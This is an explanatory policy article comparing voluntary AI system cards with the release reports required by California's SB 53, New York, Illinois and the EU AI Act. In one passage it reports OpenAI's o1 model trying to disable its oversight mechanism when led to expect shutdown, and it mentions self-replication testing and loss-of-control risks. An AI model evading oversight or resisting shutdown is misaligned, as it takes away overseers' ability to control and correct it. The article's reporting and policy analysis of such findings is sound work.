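# Legally required release reports for frontier AI models compared with voluntary system cards

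## System cards and the laws that now require release reports

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model. It describes what the model can do, which tests the developer and outside experts ran on it, which risks they found and what the developer did about them. Most leading developers have published system cards since 2023. They did so voluntarily, and each company decided what to include. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act have since made part of this practice mandatory for developers of the most capable models. The laws differ on what developers must document and who can read it.

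An older name for such a document is "model card". In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) say that a model card describes one trained model, while a system card also covers the filters, interfaces, data and monitoring around it. Companies use the names more loosely. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, Google publishes model cards, and Microsoft issues "Transparency Notes" for its Copilot products. Meta has a library of 22 system cards, most of them about how Facebook and Instagram rank what users see. Here, "system card" means both kinds, except where the difference matters.

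### From model cards to the GPT-4 system card

The idea began with *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a record of one or two pages. Most of the team worked at Google, and they presented the paper at a conference on fairness in January 2019. They were concerned about bias. Commercial face-recognition systems had made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people, and this came to light only after companies had started using the systems. The card therefore had to break test results down by group (age, sex, skin type) and by combinations of groups. It had nine sections, from basic details and intended uses to ethical considerations and caveats.

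Mitchell and colleagues also allowed companies to keep some information secret. They noted that information about training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and wrote that a card should not oblige a company to reveal proprietary techniques. Their proposal relied on persuasion, although they knew of a legal precedent, the US Food and Drug Administration's requirement from 1998 that drug trials report results by age, race and gender.

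In March 2023, OpenAI attached a system card to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which set the pattern for today's cards. A footnote credits the earlier work on model cards and system cards, but the focus had shifted from unequal error rates to twelve risk areas, including disinformation, cybersecurity, weapons and "risky emergent behaviors". Starting in August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to attack the model and look for failures, a practice known as red teaming. The card compares an early version of GPT-4, with minimal safeguards, to the version OpenAI launched.

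The GPT-4 system card reports that red teamers put the same weapons-related questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. They found that GPT-4 sometimes shortened the research by several hours without loss of accuracy, although many of its answers were too vague to use. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, ran a preliminary test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and OpenAI reported that it probably could not yet do so. The card also discloses that its examples are "cherry picked" and that the choice of red teamers, mostly people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, biased the results.

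The same report omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. So from the beginning, the voluntary system card included a good deal of candid information about risk but almost nothing about how the company had built the model, and readers had no way to make the company disclose more.

OpenAI continued to publish system cards. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists cards for GPT-4V (the version of GPT-4 that reads images), the image generator DALL-E 3, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1.

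### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Governments first tried to spread the practice through voluntary agreements. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the companies promised to publish "transparency reports" on their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. A second round followed in September. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) commits companies to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope" and says these reports should include the safety evaluations conducted. The word "significant" leaves companies some freedom to decide that a release does not count.

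The pledges were presented as an interim arrangement. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* described them as an immediate measure ahead of a longer-term push, and OpenAI promised in *Moving AI governance forward* to do research that could help inform regulation.

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the UK government and South Korea secured the next round of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from 16 companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that the companies promised to be generally open about their approach to safety and to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, unless they had already done so. A safety framework states how a company measures and handles severe risks across all its models, while a system card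 reports on one model. SB 53 now requires both. More companies joined the Seoul commitments later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows additions up to February 2025.

### The argument for compulsory disclosure

California's law grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier AI, in September 2024. That same month, he asked three scholars to work out a better approach. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June 2025. The report endorses no particular bill, but it makes the fullest case for requiring developers to disclose.

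The case begins with the fact that developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do and what might go wrong, and they earn money by selling them. The report's main historical warning is tobacco. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, yet they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on the packet. Internal evidence came out through lawsuits, which the companies settled in 1998 for an estimated $200 to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

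The comparison with cigarette makers is not perfect, and the California Report itself contains a counterexample. As evidence that models can behave deceptively, it quotes OpenAI's system card for o1. In tests that led the model to expect a shutdown and monitoring, it tried to disable the oversight mechanism 5% of the time. Cigarette makers did not volunteer findings of that sort, but OpenAI could have left this one out.

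Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index as evidence that voluntary disclosure leaves gaps. The index scored 14 developers on how much they made public. The average score was 47% for information on risks, 31% for safeguards against them, 32% for the sources of training data and 15% for a model's effects once in use. These averages combine careful companies with secretive ones, and some of what they measure, especially downstream effects, could hardly appear in a document published on release day. Even so, 31% on safeguards is poor a year after the White House pledges.

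The usual objections to required disclosure are that it gives away trade secrets, helps attackers, slows companies down and, in the United States, may violate the First Amendment by compelling speech. Bommasani and colleagues reply that the industry can still become more open without sacrificing other goals. Companies already produce much of the information for internal use. They can publish facts that competitors already know with little harm to themselves, and give commercially sensitive ones to the government alone. Courts are also more likely to uphold a duty to disclose, they note, when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A model's release date plainly meets that standard, but it is less clear whether a company's estimate of catastrophic risk does.

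They argue for "trust but verify", which adds outside evaluators and protected whistleblowers to publication so that developers' disclosures can be checked. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* is more sceptical and points out that financial disclosure rules did not prevent the crash of 2008. On that view, a law can require a company to describe its precautions without requiring it to show that they work.

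### Training compute and the two laws

Both laws have to say which models they cover, and both do it mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, stress that this is a total and should not be confused with a chip's speed. In the simplest case

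training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training.

Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Ten thousand of these chips at full speed would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in a little over five weeks, and California's threshold of 10^26 in about a year. Real chips run below their rated speed, so training takes longer or needs more of them. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would grow tenfold, the gap between the two thresholds, in about twenty months.

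The law uses the number of operations used in training as a proxy for danger because more compute has tended to produce more capable models, which can do more harm. A developer can also estimate this number before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. The number is easy to calculate, and a company that supplies the chips can check it. Small firms that cannot afford a training run large enough to qualify stay outside the law.

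The weaknesses of compute thresholds are just as well known. As algorithms improve, models reach the same ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold becomes a less accurate measure of risk. Improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's ability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would. Heim and Koessler would still exclude the compute used for these improvements because it is small and hard to measure, but the AI Act's recitals include it. The California Report adds that developers now use more compute when a model is answering questions, which measures of training compute leave out. Like Heim and Koessler, it concludes that compute should serve only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

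California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of "frontier models", meaning foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, must publish a transparency report when they release such a model or substantially modify it. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year together with their affiliates, have heavier duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The revenue threshold is in tension with the California Report, which warned against thresholds based on company size because small firms can build influential models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless traces the law's design to that report, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence for later policy, and counts New York and Illinois among the states that have followed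 it.

The EU's AI Act covers much more than general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for providers of these models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model and publish a summary of the training data. If a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. Much of the paperwork goes to officials and is never made public.

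### Who reads the documents, and what a legal duty can change

Mitchell and colleagues already listed many intended readers, from software developers to people affected by a model's decisions. For a business customer, the useful parts are the test results and known weaknesses. In the kind of case Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe, a bank that sees low accuracy on some topic can put an employee between the model and the client. They also complain that every developer uses its own format, which makes products hard to compare. The California Report's main reason for preferring public reports to private ones is that researchers, journalists and civil society groups are often the first to notice harm. Governments read the reports to buy AI, write policy and enforce rules.

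A legal requirement to report an item may lead developers to disclose information they had not published. Training compute is an obvious candidate, since OpenAI withheld the figure for GPT-4.

A law may also require information that developers already publish voluntarily. The companies that signed the White House pledges had promised to report on their systems' abilities and limits before any statute told them to, so a law that asks for this may leave the text of a system card unchanged. But the developer can no longer legally omit the information from its next card, and under SB 53 an omission can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Companies have begun to revise their existing practice with this in mind. OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* puts relevant parts of the company's safety approach into a public document "focused on specific regulatory obligations".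 CIO Dive reports that OpenAI cited the EU's Code of Practice in it.

The law may set a minimum below what developers already do. Stanford Law School observes that SB 53 requires summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments without defining an adequate assessment. A few paragraphs might satisfy such a rule, whereas the 2023 GPT-4 system card gave whole sections to single risks. A low minimum adds nothing to the best cards, but it can require a report from a company that would otherwise publish none. It could also lead a company that discloses more than the minimum to write less.

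Whether a legally required report reveals anything new can differ by company, because a disclosure that is routine in Anthropic's system cards may be new for a developer that hasn't made a practice of it. It also depends on the reader. If a company reports its training compute only in a confidential file, EU officials get that information but the public doesn't.

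## What California requires when a frontier model is released

California requires every frontier developer to publish a release report with seven basic facts about a new frontier model. Large frontier developers must add four summaries about catastrophic risk. Both lists, which together take up less than a page, are in subdivision (c) of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, available online at Public.Law.

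### When the duty begins

A developer must publish the report when it "deploys" a model. The enacted text, available in full as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". That covers a public chatbot, paid access for programmers and model weights that anyone can download. A launch restricted to a handful of companies also counts, because the definition sets no minimum number of customers.

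The definition leaves out access whose "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model. A developer can therefore send an unfinished model to red teamers without publishing anything first. The exclusion is less clear when selected customers try an early version and also use it for their ordinary work, because either purpose could be the primary one.

A developer could use a frontier model for its own research for months without publishing a release report, because use inside the company, where no third party gets the model, is not deployment. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

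The developer must post the release report in a clear and conspicuous place on its website by the time it deploys the model. A company that published its system card three weeks after launching a model would break this rule. The same deadline applies to a "substantially modified" version of an existing frontier model. The statute leaves large developers to define that phrase in their own frameworks.

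### Seven facts from every frontier developer

1. **The developer's website.** The report has to appear on that website anyway, so this item helps only a reader who comes across a copy elsewhere.
2. **A way for a natural person to communicate with the developer.** A "natural person" is a human being, as opposed to a company. An email address or a web form would seem to be enough, and the developer has no duty to answer.
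3. **The model's release date.**
4. **The languages the model supports.** The statute does not define "supports", and the developer need not report how much worse the model performs in one language than in another.
5. **The modalities of output it supports,** such as text, images or sound. The developer does not have to list the kinds of input the model accepts.
6. **Its intended uses.**
7. **Any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use.** This presumably means rules for all users, such as a ban on weapons work, and not the terms of one customer's contract.

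A company could put all seven required items on a web page in an afternoon. They correspond roughly to the first two of the nine sections that Mitchell and colleagues proposed for model cards in 2018, basic details and intended uses. They don't include test results, which were the reason for having a card, or training compute, even though it determines which models the law covers.

### Four summaries from large developers

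A frontier developer above the $500 million revenue line must also summarize:

8. **the assessments of catastrophic risk** from the model that it carried out under its frontier AI framework;
9. **the results** of those assessments;
10. **the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;**
11. **other steps it took to fulfil the requirements of the framework** for this model.

"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following in that incident:

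- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or commit an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risk from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. OpenAI's red teamers had already made this comparison between GPT-4 and search engines. But several subjects of the GPT-4 system card, such as disinformation, do not fit the definition, so a large developer can leave them out of its report.

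The content of the four summaries depends on the framework, which the developer writes itself. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies and its use of outside evaluators. The state sets no thresholds and names no tests, so a developer whose framework provides for only two tests has only two to summarize. The statute also does not require developers to use outside evaluators before a release, so a developer could apparently satisfy item 10 by writing that there were none.

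Item 11 makes the report a record of whether the developer did what it promised in its framework. For example, the framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model, so a summary of that review for the released model arguably belongs under this item.

The statute does not define "summaries" or set a minimum level of detail. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September 2025, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

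### The system-card clause and the best-practice clause

Paragraph (c)(3) allows a developer to publish the required information "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card", rather than in a separate document. The clause applies separately to the seven facts and to the four summaries, so a developer could put the facts on a product page and the summaries in a system card. Even a very long system card is not enough if it omits the supported languages, unless the developer publishes them elsewhere.

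This spares companies that already publish system cards from duplicating their work. It also makes compliance harder to see, because the developer does not have to mark which passages of a long card the statute requires and which are voluntary.

Under paragraph (c)(4), developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed "industry best practices". The clause probably prevents the state from arguing that a thin summary is unlawful merely because other companies publish more. Best practices can still become binding through a large developer's framework, which must describe how the developer incorporates industry-consensus best practices and which the developer must then follow. If a developer promises in its framework to publish full test results with every model, it is legally required to do so, even though subdivision (c) alone requires only a summary.

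### What the bill would have required in July 2025

State Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote the vetoed SB 1047, first proposed a more demanding report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection examined that version for a hearing on 16 July 2025. It required none of the seven basic facts, but developers would have had to publish the results of their risk assessments, the steps they took in response, and the results of any assessment of their safeguards. They would also have had to disclose when and how much access outside evaluators had before release, whether those evaluators were independent, and how the company had limited their work or what they could tell the public and officials.

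Wiener then agreed to stricter committee amendments, which would have required developers to explain why their evidence supported their conclusions and to state whether the model had reached one of their own danger thresholds. Developers would also have had to give their reasons for releasing each model. The earlier draft required reasons only if the release would pose a catastrophic risk.

The committee took the idea of reporting thresholds from existing system cards. It quoted the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which Google disclosed that the model had passed an "early warning" threshold for cyberattacks. It also quoted the card for o3 and o4-mini, in which OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The amendment would have required every covered developer to disclose the kind of information that Google and OpenAI had disclosed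 voluntarily.

The committee passed the bill 10 to 0. Legislators then narrowed it to meet opponents' objections, and by September the release report had changed considerably.

| Subject | Text with the July amendments | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers above 10^26 operations with over $100 million in revenue | Seven facts from all developers above 10^26 operations; four summaries from those with over $500 million in revenue |
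| Risk assessments | Results, the reasoning behind them and steps taken in response | Summaries of the assessments and their results |
| Danger thresholds | Whether the model reached one, and what the developer did | No separate item |
| Outside evaluators | Time and extent of access, independence, limits on testing and disclosure | Summary of the extent of their involvement |
| Decision to release | Reasons, process and limits of the evidence | No separate item |
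| Risk from internal use | Assessments published on the developer's website | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |

Readers probably lose the most from the cuts to the item on outside evaluators. Knowing that an outside group tested a model is of little use if the group had two days with an early version and could not publish what it found. The July text would have required the developer to disclose those conditions, but the enacted text lets it name the group without describing them. A summary of results may well mention a crossed threshold, and some developers will explain why they released a model, but the enacted text dropped both as separate requirements.

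Some changes made the bill stricter. The July amendments would have exempted developers with revenue of $100 million or less, but the final law requires them to report the seven facts. It also requires large developers to "comply with" their frameworks, while the July text required them only to write, implement and publish them.

The legislature's stated reasons also changed. In July, the bill's findings stated that developers had already voluntarily committed to releasing the results of risk assessments. The enacted findings state that the major developers have made frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. They call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had similarly complained in its September analysis that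 model cards vary widely in detail and can create a false impression that some models are safer than others.

The law only partly addresses that complaint. It gives large developers a common list of headings, but a company may comply whether it writes two sentences under a heading or forty pages.

Anthropic supported the bill, saying it would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". In its letter to the committee, it argued that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. Anthropic had an interest in making this argument, since a rule that matches its own practice requires little change from Anthropic and binds its competitors. The enacted minimum is also low enough that a company could remove much of a detailed system card and still comply.

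### The penalty reaches only large developers

Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large frontier developer that fails to publish a compliant report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The same maximum applies if the developer fails to report a safety incident, fails to follow its own framework or makes a false or misleading statement prohibited by the act. Only the Attorney General can bring a case for these penalties.

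SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to publish the seven facts but sets no fine if they don't. A start-up would be in this group if it had raised enough money to train a model above 10^26 operations but had little revenue so far. Employees who handle such a company's most serious safety risks may tell the Attorney General that it hasn't published them, and the act protects those employees from retaliation, but the Attorney General cannot seek a penalty from the company under the act.

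The statute does not specify how to count violations. Because it penalizes failure to publish "a compliant document", a report that lacks two of the four summaries may well count as a single violation. Even the full $1 million penalty would be about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for the biggest developers.

The enacted law cut the maximum penalty for the worst violations from $10 million to $1 million but raised the maximum for an ordinary missing report. The committee's September analysis lists the penalty among the provisions that legislators weakened, citing the drop from $10 million. The July amendments had reserved that maximum for repeated, knowing violations that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. A knowing violation that endangered nobody would have carried a fine of up to $100,000. A developer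 that unknowingly missed a deadline and endangered nobody would have paid at most $10,000, and for a first violation it would have had 30 days to publish the report and pay nothing. The enacted law removed these tiers and the grace period. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and unsuccessfully asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes.

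### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois require much the same release report as California and differ mainly in how they enforce it. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and lawmakers rewrote it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, Morrison Foerster considers the reports required by New York and California identical. New York's fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations, according to BillTrack50 (2026), and large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a state office. Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires a report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. It also requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year,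 which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026). California's bill once included audits that would have started two years later, but the state dropped them.

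## What EU law requires for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act requires developers to describe their models in several documents for different readers. Developers have to publish only one of these, a summary of the training data, whereas California requires them to publish the whole release report.

### Which models the rules cover

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because this definition is hard to apply to a particular model, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a numerical test. A model normally counts if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. On Heim and Koessler's figures, ten thousand A100 chips running at full speed would reach that total in about nine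 hours. The test is only indicative. A model that just transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it, and an unusually versatile model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations can still count.

A model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training uses 10^25 operations. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The provider may argue that the model does not pose such a risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or reach. California's threshold is higher, so a developer that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations comes under the EU's strictest rules, but California does not require it to publish a release report.

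The duties begin when a provider places the model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this includes building the model into a product the company itself offers. An exception applies to purely internal processes that are not essential to any outside customer's service and don't affect people's rights, but it does not cover models with systemic risk. Unlike California's release report requirement, the EU rules could therefore apply to a frontier model that a developer uses only in-house, at least if it does so in Europe.

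### The technical file

Article 53 sets out the four duties that apply to all providers. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the text as amended up to 27 July 2026. Providers must draw up technical documentation on the model, "including its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation", and keep it up to date. They have to submit this documentation only if the AI Office or a national authority asks for it.

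The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) sets the minimum contents of a model's technical documentation, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". Section 1 lists eleven items for all providers. The Code of Practice turns these items into a questionnaire, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Boxes beside each field show whether it is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers (companies that build the model into their own products).

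| Annex XI item | What the Form asks for | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and the kinds of AI system the model can go into | Intended or prohibited uses; suitable or unsuitable kinds of system | All three |
| Acceptable use policies | A link or a copy | All three |
| Release date and distribution | First release and EU release; distribution channels | Dates: all three. Channels: officials get the full list, downstream providers those open to them |
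| Architecture and number of parameters | A general description of the architecture; total size | Architecture: all three. Exact size: AI Office. Size range: the other two |
| Type and format of inputs and outputs | Text, images, audio, video or other; maximum sizes | Types: all three. Maximum sizes: AI Office and downstream providers |
| Licence | A link to the licence; the type of licence | Link: officials. Type: downstream providers |
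| Technical means of integration | Tools, instructions, hardware and software needed | Downstream providers |
| Design of the model and its training | Main training stages, key choices and the reasons for them | AI Office and national authorities |
| Data for training, testing and validation | Type, origin, selection, amount and cleaning of the data; checks for unsuitable sources and bias | Type, origin and cleaning: all three. The rest: officials |
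| Computing resources and training time | Operations used; length of training | Detailed figures: AI Office. Rough figures: national authorities |
| Energy consumption | Energy used for training; operations needed for a sample task | AI Office and national authorities |

Only four of these items closely match any of California's seven basic facts: the release date, the types of output, the intended uses and the restrictions on use. The others mostly concern how the company built the model, which California does not require companies to report.

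The Form often gives different readers the same fact at different levels of precision. If a model has 410 billion parameters, the AI Office can learn that number, while national authorities and downstream providers see only that it is between 100 and 500 billion.

OpenAI's GPT-4 report left out five basic facts about how the company built the model, including its size and hardware. The Form covers all five, and a provider must even state its training time in days of work by a named type of chip. But only the AI Office can obtain all five in full, and the public can obtain none of them through the Form.

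Under the Form's rules, officials must also state the legal basis and purpose of a request, and may ask only for items strictly necessary for the task. National authorities send their requests through the AI Office, mainly to check a high-risk product that one company has built on another company's model. If nobody asks, the file stays with the provider. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to keep each version of the file for ten years after the model's launch, so officials investigating a later incident can see what the company had recorded at the time. The chapter also encourages signatories to consider publishing parts of the file, much as California encourages disclosure beyond its minimum.

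The Form recommends short answers for most fields, such as 20 words on architecture, 200 on the reasons for key design choices and 400 on the training process. Its recommended lengths add up to about 3,000 words, far less than a typical system card from a leading developer.

The Form also has no field for test results, although Article 53 requires the file to include the results of the model's evaluation. The gap comes from Annex XI, which lists evaluation results only in Section 2, for models with systemic risk. A provider of a model without systemic risk could therefore complete the Form and still have no test results in its file. It is doubtful that such a file would satisfy Article 53, because Annex XI sets only a minimum.

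### Information for companies that build on the model

The second duty in Article 53 concerns downstream providers, such as a software firm that builds a recruitment tool on a model it did not train. The firm may have its own legal duties under the AI Act, which it cannot meet if it knows nothing about the model inside its product.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the information that companies building a model into their own AI systems must receive. Much of the list repeats Annex XI: intended tasks, use policies, release date, architecture, number of parameters, inputs and outputs, licence, and the type, origin and cleaning of the data. Annex XII adds practical details, such as how the model works with outside hardware and software and which software versions it needs. It leaves out training compute, energy use and the reasoning behind the design.

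Signatories of the Code must give this information to downstream providers without waiting for a request. If a downstream provider needs more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, the signatory normally has 14 days to supply it. Article 53 lets providers protect trade secrets when sharing this information, which may be why the Form requires only a range where Annex XII lists the "number of parameters".

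Article 53 also requires the information to give these companies a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations", but neither Annex XII nor the Form has an item for them. A public system card with test results and known weaknesses could fill that gap. Providers that don't already publish one would have to write something new when a customer asks.

### The copyright policy, the training summary and open models

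The third duty is to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the provider must identify and respect rights holders' decisions to opt their works out of text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large collections. Article 53 does not require the provider to publish the policy.

Under the fourth duty, the provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) prescribes the format.

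Providers of free and open-source models need not prepare the technical file or the information for downstream providers. To qualify, a provider must license the model so that anyone can use, change and pass it on, and must publish its parameters and information on its architecture and use. The exemption presumably exists because developers can examine such a model themselves. However, they cannot determine its training data or energy use from the parameters, so some information is lost.

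The open-source exemption does not cover the copyright policy or the training summary. It also does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a company that gives away a model trained with more than 10^25 operations must normally keep the same documentation as one that sells access.

### The added duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 also requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attack. The evaluation must include adversarial testing (red teaming). Tests must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", according to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. California sets no comparable standard for the tests that large developers summarize.

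Section 2 of Annex XI adds three items to the technical file:

- a detailed description of the evaluation methods and results, including the criteria, the measures used and how the provider looked for limitations;
- where applicable, a detailed description of adversarial testing by the company or outsiders, and of changes to the model such as fine-tuning;
- where applicable, a description of the system's architecture that explains how its software components fit together.

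The first two items cover largely the same information as a voluntary system card, such as the one for GPT-4. Annex XI requires providers to document this information but lets them keep it in the confidential file.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The Act does not specify how long a risk assessment should be or what counts as enough testing. The Code of Practice provides much of that detail. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), independent experts prepared the Code, and the AI Office published it on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the third is only for those whose models pose systemic risk.

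The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

A company that does not sign the code of practice still has every duty in Articles 53 and 55. It must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies, and it can choose the format. Meta, which has not signed, must give the AI Office the information listed in Annex XI on request, like any other provider, but it does not have to write the Model Report that signatories have promised.

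Signing the Code does not prove compliance with the Act either. The Code's Transparency chapter says that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Under Article 53, regulators presume that a company obeys the Act only if it follows harmonised standards, which are technical standards with a recognised status in EU law. These texts contradict CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which wrote that signatories benefit from this "presumption of conformity". The Code gives signatories a recognised way to argue that they comply, but the AI Office can still find their case inadequate.

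### What a Model Report contains

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to write a Safety and Security Model Report before they place a model with systemic risk on the market, and to give it to the AI Office by launch. A signatory acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before launch.

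The report must first describe the model's architecture, abilities and tendencies, how the company developed it, how people use it or will use it, and how its versions differ. It must also describe how the company wants the model to behave. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that this part covers the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. The company must also include the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user types anything.

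Signatories must always analyze four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other risks. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks similar to the first three but not manipulation. For each risk, the company must estimate how serious it is, explain its assumptions and uncertainties, and compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities.

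Signatories must report all evaluation results that help a reader understand these risks. They must describe the tasks, the scoring and the methods they used to get the best performance out of the model, and compare its scores with human scores where possible. They must also attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that an official can check whether a score reflects what the model did. A developer that picks its own examples, as OpenAI openly did in the GPT-4 system card, can make a model look better or worse than it is.

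The mitigations section lists the safeguards the company has put in place, including those that protect the model from theft, and their known limits. Stating only that the model refuses dangerous requests would not be enough if the company knew of ways around the refusals.

The Code generally requires signatories to have independent evaluators test their models. Signatories must attach any available reports from these evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and describe the access and resources the evaluators had. A company that used no outside evaluator must justify this on the grounds that either its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process or it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Under SB 53, a large developer can apparently just report that no outside evaluator took part.

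Finally, the company must explain in detail why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must state the safety margin it left, name foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold, and describe how it made the decision to proceed. For example, a developer might argue that a model gives little help with weapons because it fails at several necessary steps. The developer would then have to say what would overturn this argument, such as a new tool that makes up for those failures.

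The Code requires the Model Report to include much of what California's legislators removed from SB 53 between July and September 2025, such as the reasons for a release and the conditions under which outsiders tested the model. The Californian drafts would have made that material public, whereas under the Code it goes to the AI Office. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by an organisation that tests frontier models, draws mainly on the EU chapter and secondarily on SB 53. That makes sense, because a company that prepares the EU material in full will already have most of what it needs for California's four summaries.

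### Dates, fines and the amendments of 2026

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were already on the market comply. A model released in July 2025 can therefore stay on the market for two years without the documentation that newer models need from release.

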